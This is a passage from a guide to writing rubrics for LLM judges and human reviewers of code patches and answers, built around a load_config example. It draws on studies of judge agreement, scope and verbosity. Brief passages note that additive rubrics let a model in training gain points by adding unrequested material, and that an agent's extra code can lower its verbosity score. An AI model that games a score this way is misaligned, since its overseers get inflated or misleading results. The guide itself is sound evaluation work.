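| Yang and colleagues | An LLM using physicians' rubrics | Physicians wrote the rubrics, and two experts checked how the researchers had grouped the criteria. |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives some reason to trust its main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.62 against physicians' labels, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. But the size of the decline in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. It was 28.1 points according to DeepSeek and 8.2 according to Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge.

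Comparisons without a rubric support the claim that training made answers worse in medicine, where DeepSeek chose the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94%. In writing, both judges overwhelmingly chose the trained model. They disagreed most about science, where DeepSeek chose the untrained model in 1% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90%. DeepSeek treated the extra completeness as worth the length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. Only the people who use such answers can settle that disagreement.

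## Writing scope into a grading rubric

Human reviewers need a written scope as much as a judge does. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three raters assessed 52 patches for five bugs at Google. Every patch made the failing test pass, so the raters had to decide whether it was also a valid fix. When each rater worked from their own list of requirements, agreement was low (kappa 0.31), partly because they disagreed about unnecessary changes. When two raters used the same list, kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. These raters were also authors of the study, but three newcomers who used shared lists reached 0.66 on the same patches.

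A team can write such a rubric in five steps:

1. Write down the scope before seeing any response: what the request asks for, what has to stay as it is, and which extras the team always welcomes.
2. Turn each requirement into a criterion that two reviewers would answer the same way.
3. Decide whether unrequested material costs points, and how many.
4. Tell the judge what to look for and what to ignore.
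5. Check the rubric on invented responses whose order the team has agreed in advance, then compare the judge with human reviewers on real ones.

Step 1 applies the same labels as before (requested, needed, welcome, unwanted and unsure) to kinds of addition, because no response exists yet. For `load_config`, the maintainer might write that tests, documentation and logging are always fine, and that nothing else should change when the settings file exists.

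### Turning the scope into criteria

Suppose a first draft of the `load_config` rubric has four criteria. Response A contains the fix and a test. Response B adds schema validation, a retry wrapper, a log line and a README edit.

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns `None` when the file is missing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Still raises other errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Includes a test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
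| Handles edge cases robustly | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **12** | **9** | **12** |

The last criterion causes the whole gap. The request doesn't mention edge cases, so the judge has to guess what "robustly" covers, and B's schema validation and retry wrapper are obvious candidates. A loses a quarter of the points even though it does everything requested.

Without that criterion, both responses score 9 of 9. A tie is the right result if the team would be equally happy with either patch, but this maintainer doesn't want the schema validation or the retry wrapper. Deducting 4 points for unrequested behaviour leaves B at 5 of 9.

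A vague criterion sometimes stands for something the team cares about. If the maintainer is worried about a path that points to a folder, the rubric should specify that case and the expected behavior. The model must also be able to learn about the case from the request or the project. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found that tests can break this rule. Of 60 patches that failed a strengthened set of tests, they reclassified seven as correct because the failing test checked a detail that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message.

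A language model can draft the criteria, but the drafts need editing. Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each of 50 bugs, using the bug's description and known fix. Developers then changed 44 of the 50 rubrics, deleting text from 39 and adding text to only three.

The most common reason for revising a draft rubric, which applied to 31 rubrics, was that it contained unnecessary constraints. Some of these required unrequested material, such as extra tests, comments or dependencies. Others ruled it out in general terms, such as "changes must be minimal". In ten rubrics, the draft allowed only fixes that resembled the known one. Editing the rubrics raised the share of valid patches that the judge recognised from 66% to 93%.

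*SWE Atlas*, by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, used a similar filter for human-written rubrics. Three experts independently reviewed every task, and the researchers dropped any criterion that at least two experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

### Four ways to count excess

How the rubric counts unrequested material affects more than A and B. Suppose response C includes a test, and it catches every error and returns `None`, so it also hides unreadable files. A fourth response is an empty patch. The table shows the scores of all four on the nine-point rubric. In the third row, any unrequested behaviour reduces the score to zero.

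| Design | A: exact | B: over-scoped | C: hides errors | Empty patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence on scope | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 4-point deduction | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Pass-or-fail condition | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Separate count of unwanted changes | 9, with 0 | 9, with 2 | 6, with 1 | 3, with 0 |

**Silence on scope** gives reviewers and the judge less to disagree about. It suits work that someone will trim anyway, if every remaining criterion is specific. Shen and colleagues' prompt for AI code reviewers is close to this. A patch fails only if it misses a requirement or has a functional defect that matters, while remarks about style or complexity count as feedback. B's schema validation might still fail because it breaks existing files, but a harmless extra feature wouldn't.

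The weakness is that silence can't separate A from B, so a developer who uses the scores to choose between them has to pick at random or use some other standard. In training, silence also means a model loses no points by adding material that might meet a criterion, as with other rubrics that only add up points.

**A deduction** keeps the grade in one number and can reflect how serious the excess is, but it can penalize the same fault twice. C loses 3 points for hiding other errors, and a literal judge would then deduct 4 more because nobody asked for `None` when a file is unreadable. That leaves C with 2 points, fewer than an empty patch would get.

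A deduction can also penalize welcome additions. If the judge never sees the project's guide, it might give A a point for including a test and then deduct 4 because the request didn't mention one. The rubric therefore needs to list the exceptions to the deduction.

The team also has to choose whether to deduct points once for the whole patch or once for each unwanted part. If it deducts once, a patch with ten unwanted features loses no more points than a patch with one. Deducting for each part avoids this, but the score then depends on how the judge divides the patch into parts. The same problem arises when researchers remove parts one at a time.

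**A pass-or-fail condition** suits firm limits, such as an instruction not to touch the test files. Counting a fault twice doesn't change the result, since a patch can fail only once. The condition works poorly for matters of degree, because it gives B, which a maintainer could trim in a minute, the same score as C. If every response in a group breaks the condition, the scores also don't distinguish between them.

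Mistakes by the judge also matter more. Suppose a patch must pass all 18 criteria, and the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing a good patch on each one. About 30% of good patches would then fail (1 − 0.98¹⁸).

**A separate scope score** preserves the most information. The team can see that B is correct but contains two unwanted changes, and decide later how much that matters. But someone still has to combine the scores to produce a ranking, and the scope score means little by itself, since the empty patch scores as well on scope as A does.

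Every rubric design except silence on scope can favour responses that do too little. Raghavendra and colleagues describe a task that required adding a new method to replace two old ones and removing some of the old code. One agent added the new method but left the old code in place. A general preference for small changes would favour that patch over one that also made the deletions. When a task includes deletions, the rubric has to list them explicitly.

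### What published criteria reward

*HelpSteer2* keeps correctness and length apart. *HelpSteer2* (2024) is a dataset of answers that people rated on several qualities, mainly for training reward models. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, gave two small LLM judges scales for the same qualities. In shortened form, two of the scales are:

| Score | Correctness | Verbosity |
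|---|---|---|
| 0 | Completely wrong, or attempts the wrong task | As concise as possible, with nothing beyond the request |
| 1 | Mostly wrong or incomplete, perhaps with irrelevant information | Short, but some words or details could still go |
| 2 | A mix of right and wrong | Average length for the request |
| 3 | Mostly right, with a little missing | On the long side |
| 4 | Completely right, with no necessary details missing | Especially long, or full of extra detail |

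The top correctness score doesn't require anything beyond the request, which is a good feature to copy. The verbosity scale, however, mixes padding with unrequested material. Its description of a 4 explicitly allows the length to come from either repetition or "rich and insightful detail". In the earlier train example, one answer could add thanks for the question and another could add the time of Monday's first train. Both would probably score 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, even though the traveller might want to know the time of Monday's train.

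A scope score therefore needs its own question, such as "Does the answer include information that the request doesn't ask for or need?" The team also has to decide which verbosity score is best, because the scale only describes an answer's length, and a 0 isn't always better than a 2.

Verbosity scores can also be unstable. Saha and colleagues collected 30 ratings of each of 1,000 answers, then simulated averaging a limited number of them. With about 50 draws per answer, the largest error in Llama 3.1 8B's average verbosity score was 0.52 points, compared with 0.38 to 0.42 for its other three scales. The difference between scales was much smaller for GPT-4.1 nano, and larger models may be steadier.

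The researchers plot the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings and call it high, but they don't state a coefficient in their discussion. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out a constant shift, such as a judge scoring every answer one point more verbose than people did.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures verbose code in programs that agents wrote and repeatedly extended. In the benchmark's first release, an LLM judge looked for 45 general faults, including "narration comments", "unrequested features" and "handrolled standard operations". The score added these to the faults found by pattern-matching rules and divided the total by the number of lines. Each flagged passage counted once, so an unrequested feature of 80 lines could count the same as one needless comment. The release gave no figure for how well the judge agreed with people.

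The later version drops the LLM judge from this score. It uses 137 pattern-matching rules and a check for duplicated code:

verbosity = lines that are flagged or duplicated / all lines

A rule based only on the code is easier to reproduce, but it can't detect whether anyone requested a feature. An agent that adds an unrequested feature can even lower its verbosity score, the share of lines that are flagged. If 20 of a program's 100 lines are flagged, its verbosity is 0.20. Adding 100 unflagged lines for an unrequested feature lowers it to 0.10.

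Orlanski and colleagues found that the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as human code in 473 open-source projects. This comparison doesn't show whether reviewers would agree with the scores.

*SWE Atlas* includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent has to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. A patch succeeds only if it passes the tests and meets every mandatory criterion. These criteria cover the new structure, the removal of old code and specific faults. Updating the documentation earns separate credit that doesn't affect whether the patch succeeds.

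One task asks the agent to turn part of a load-testing tool into a shared package and increase a timeout to 10 seconds. Of its 18 criteria, 14 concern things to add or replace, two require removing old definitions, and two describe faults (causing a compilation error and modifying existing test files). The request also limits the agent to "the minimal changes", but no criterion covers this, so a patch that added an unrequested retry wrapper could meet all 18.

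A rubric that names particular faults is easier to apply, but it misses faults that nobody expected. Across eight models, patches passed 89 to 94% of the criteria about faults and 41 to 70% of those about the new structure.

Raghavendra and colleagues measured agreement between human graders and the judges on 200 criterion-level decisions, and found a kappa of 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5. These figures combine refactoring with two other kinds of task, and the researchers don't give separate figures for refactoring or for the criteria about faults. Because patches rarely have the listed faults, a judge could miss many of them without lowering the combined figure much.

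### Instructing the judge

The judge needs the request, the project's standing rules, the response and the rubric. The developers' fix is a poor substitute for the rubric. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the judge's agreement with human verdicts (kappa) was 0.39 when it had the developers' fix and 0.57 when it had an edited rubric instead.

The *SWE Atlas* prompt contains several instructions worth copying. The judge must assess one criterion at a time, answer yes or no, and give its reason. It must also ignore whether the behaviour in the criterion is desirable. The rubric's writers decide that instead, so a judge biased toward defensive code has less opportunity to reward it.

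Criteria about faults need careful wording. In *SWE Atlas*, the judge answers "yes" when the fault is present, and a program later converts this into a failure. This works for a criterion such as "Modifies existing test files". But the prompt also includes an example that begins "Does NOT introduce", for which the judge must answer "yes" when the patch *does* introduce the fault. A judge that read the criterion literally would give the opposite answer. It's safer to describe the fault itself without using "not".

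For `load_config`, the judge could receive this question:

> When the settings file exists, does the patch change what `load_config` returns, which errors it raises or how long it takes? Ignore tests, documentation and logging. Quote the lines responsible, or answer "unsure" if you can't tell from the patch.

This is much more specific than asking whether the patch "stays in scope". It also leaves the scoring to the program that adds up the points, which can check whether another criterion has already penalised the same lines. *HelpSteer2* similarly let its human raters record that they weren't confident about an answer's correctness.

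A separate field for remarks lets the judge mention a fault without lowering the score, but the prompt has to specify clearly which faults do lower it. Shen and colleagues let the judge decide which defects mattered. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches at three levels of reasoning effort. The models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 163 of those cases (56%) the review described a specific functional concern.

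Some of these acceptances may have been right. For 32 of the 55 patches that the researchers counted as wrong, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Language models classified both the concerns and the requirements, and no human checked the results. But if a reviewer can describe a problem and still pass the patch, the prompt needs to specify which problems are grounds for rejection.

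The judge's settings also have to stay fixed. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend using one version of the judge for all scores that a team compares.

### Where a rubric judge and people disagree about excess

Shen and colleagues cite a study by Shi and colleagues as evidence that human involvement can make a patch judge reliable. Shi and colleagues tested their edited rubrics on 115 patches for 48 bugs. Three raters marked each patch as valid or invalid and discussed disagreements until they agreed. The judge's kappa with their final verdicts was 0.57. It was 0.75 on the 81 patches where the raters had agreed from the start, but those were probably the easier cases.

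Unnecessary changes accounted for nine of the 34 patches on which the raters initially disagreed and nine of the 25 on which the judge disagreed with the final verdict.

The judge accepted 22 patches that people had rejected and rejected only three that people had accepted, so it was more lenient than people in at least six of the nine disagreements about unnecessary changes. This suggests a scope bias in favour of extra code, but the evidence comes from very few patches, one judge and one company's repair system.

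The researchers propose a "Rule of Minimalism" for future work, under which any patch with unnecessary changes would be invalid. This pass-or-fail condition on scope resembles the "changes must be minimal" requirement that developers had deleted from the drafts. One rule for every bug might well make verdicts more consistent. But if "unnecessary" covers everything the fix doesn't need, the rule would also reject a version of A that adds a helpful README sentence. The raters and the judge could then agree and still reject patches that the maintainer wants.

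### Testing the rubric on a small set

Shi and colleagues also suggest letting reviewers try out a rubric on a varied set of patches. A team can start with invented patches, because it knows exactly what each one contains. The set should include exact, padded, over-scoped and incomplete patches, and it helps to add an empty patch and one with only welcome extras.

The team agrees on the expected order before anyone calculates a score. Suppose the `load_config` maintainer would rather trim B than accept C, which hides errors. The exact, padded and welcome versions then tie for first, followed by B, C and the empty patch, in that order. The table compares this order with the scores under the nine-point rubric, first with a 4-point deduction for any unrequested behaviour and then with a revised version.

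| Response | Expected place | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: A | Joint first | 9 | 9 |
| Padded: A, plus comments that repeat the code in English | Joint first | 9 | 9 |
| Welcome extras: A, plus the README sentence and log line | Joint first | 5 | 9 |
| Over-scoped: B | Fourth | 5 | 7 |
| Incomplete: C | Fifth | 2 | 6 |
| Empty patch | Last | 3 | 0 |

The first version ranks two responses incorrectly. It counts the welcome log line as unrequested behaviour, so that response ties with B. It also ranks the empty patch above C, partly because a patch that changes nothing gets 3 points for still raising other errors.

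The revised version makes four changes:

- The 3 points for other errors are available only if the patch returns `None` for a missing file.
- The deduction applies only to behaviour when the file exists, and ignores tests, documentation and logging.
- A fault that has already lost points under another criterion doesn't also trigger the deduction.
- The deduction is 2 points instead of 4.

The last change follows from the expected order, which ranks B above C. C now scores 6, so B has to lose fewer than 3 of its 9 points to stay ahead. If the maintainer had preferred C, a deduction of 4 would have been right.

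Trying the rubric on more cases may reveal more choices to make. The fix without its test would score 8, one point above B. If the maintainer prefers B, the test needs more weight or the deduction needs to be smaller. The revised rubric also gives the padded response full marks, so a team that wants shorter comments will need a criterion for them.

These scores come from applying the rubric by hand. If the resulting order is wrong, the team needs to change the rubric. If it's right but the judge produces a different order, the problem is the judge or its instructions. It helps to repeat the exercise on about ten tasks and to set a few aside until the revisions are finished. Otherwise the rubric may work only on the examples it was tuned on.

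A small set of test questions works well for exposing faulty rules but can't establish that a judge is reliable. A judge that answers 20 out of 20 scope questions correctly could still have a true error rate of about one in six. Excess material invented for a test may also be easier to spot than the excess that models produce.

The final check therefore compares the judge with several human reviewers on real responses, following the earlier procedure. The team should report agreement on the scope questions separately from the rest of the rubric, and count the judge's errors in each direction. If the judge wrongly accepts about as many extras as it wrongly rejects, the rubric needs clearer wording. If nearly all the errors are wrongly accepted extras, the judge has a scope bias that the rubric hasn't removed.
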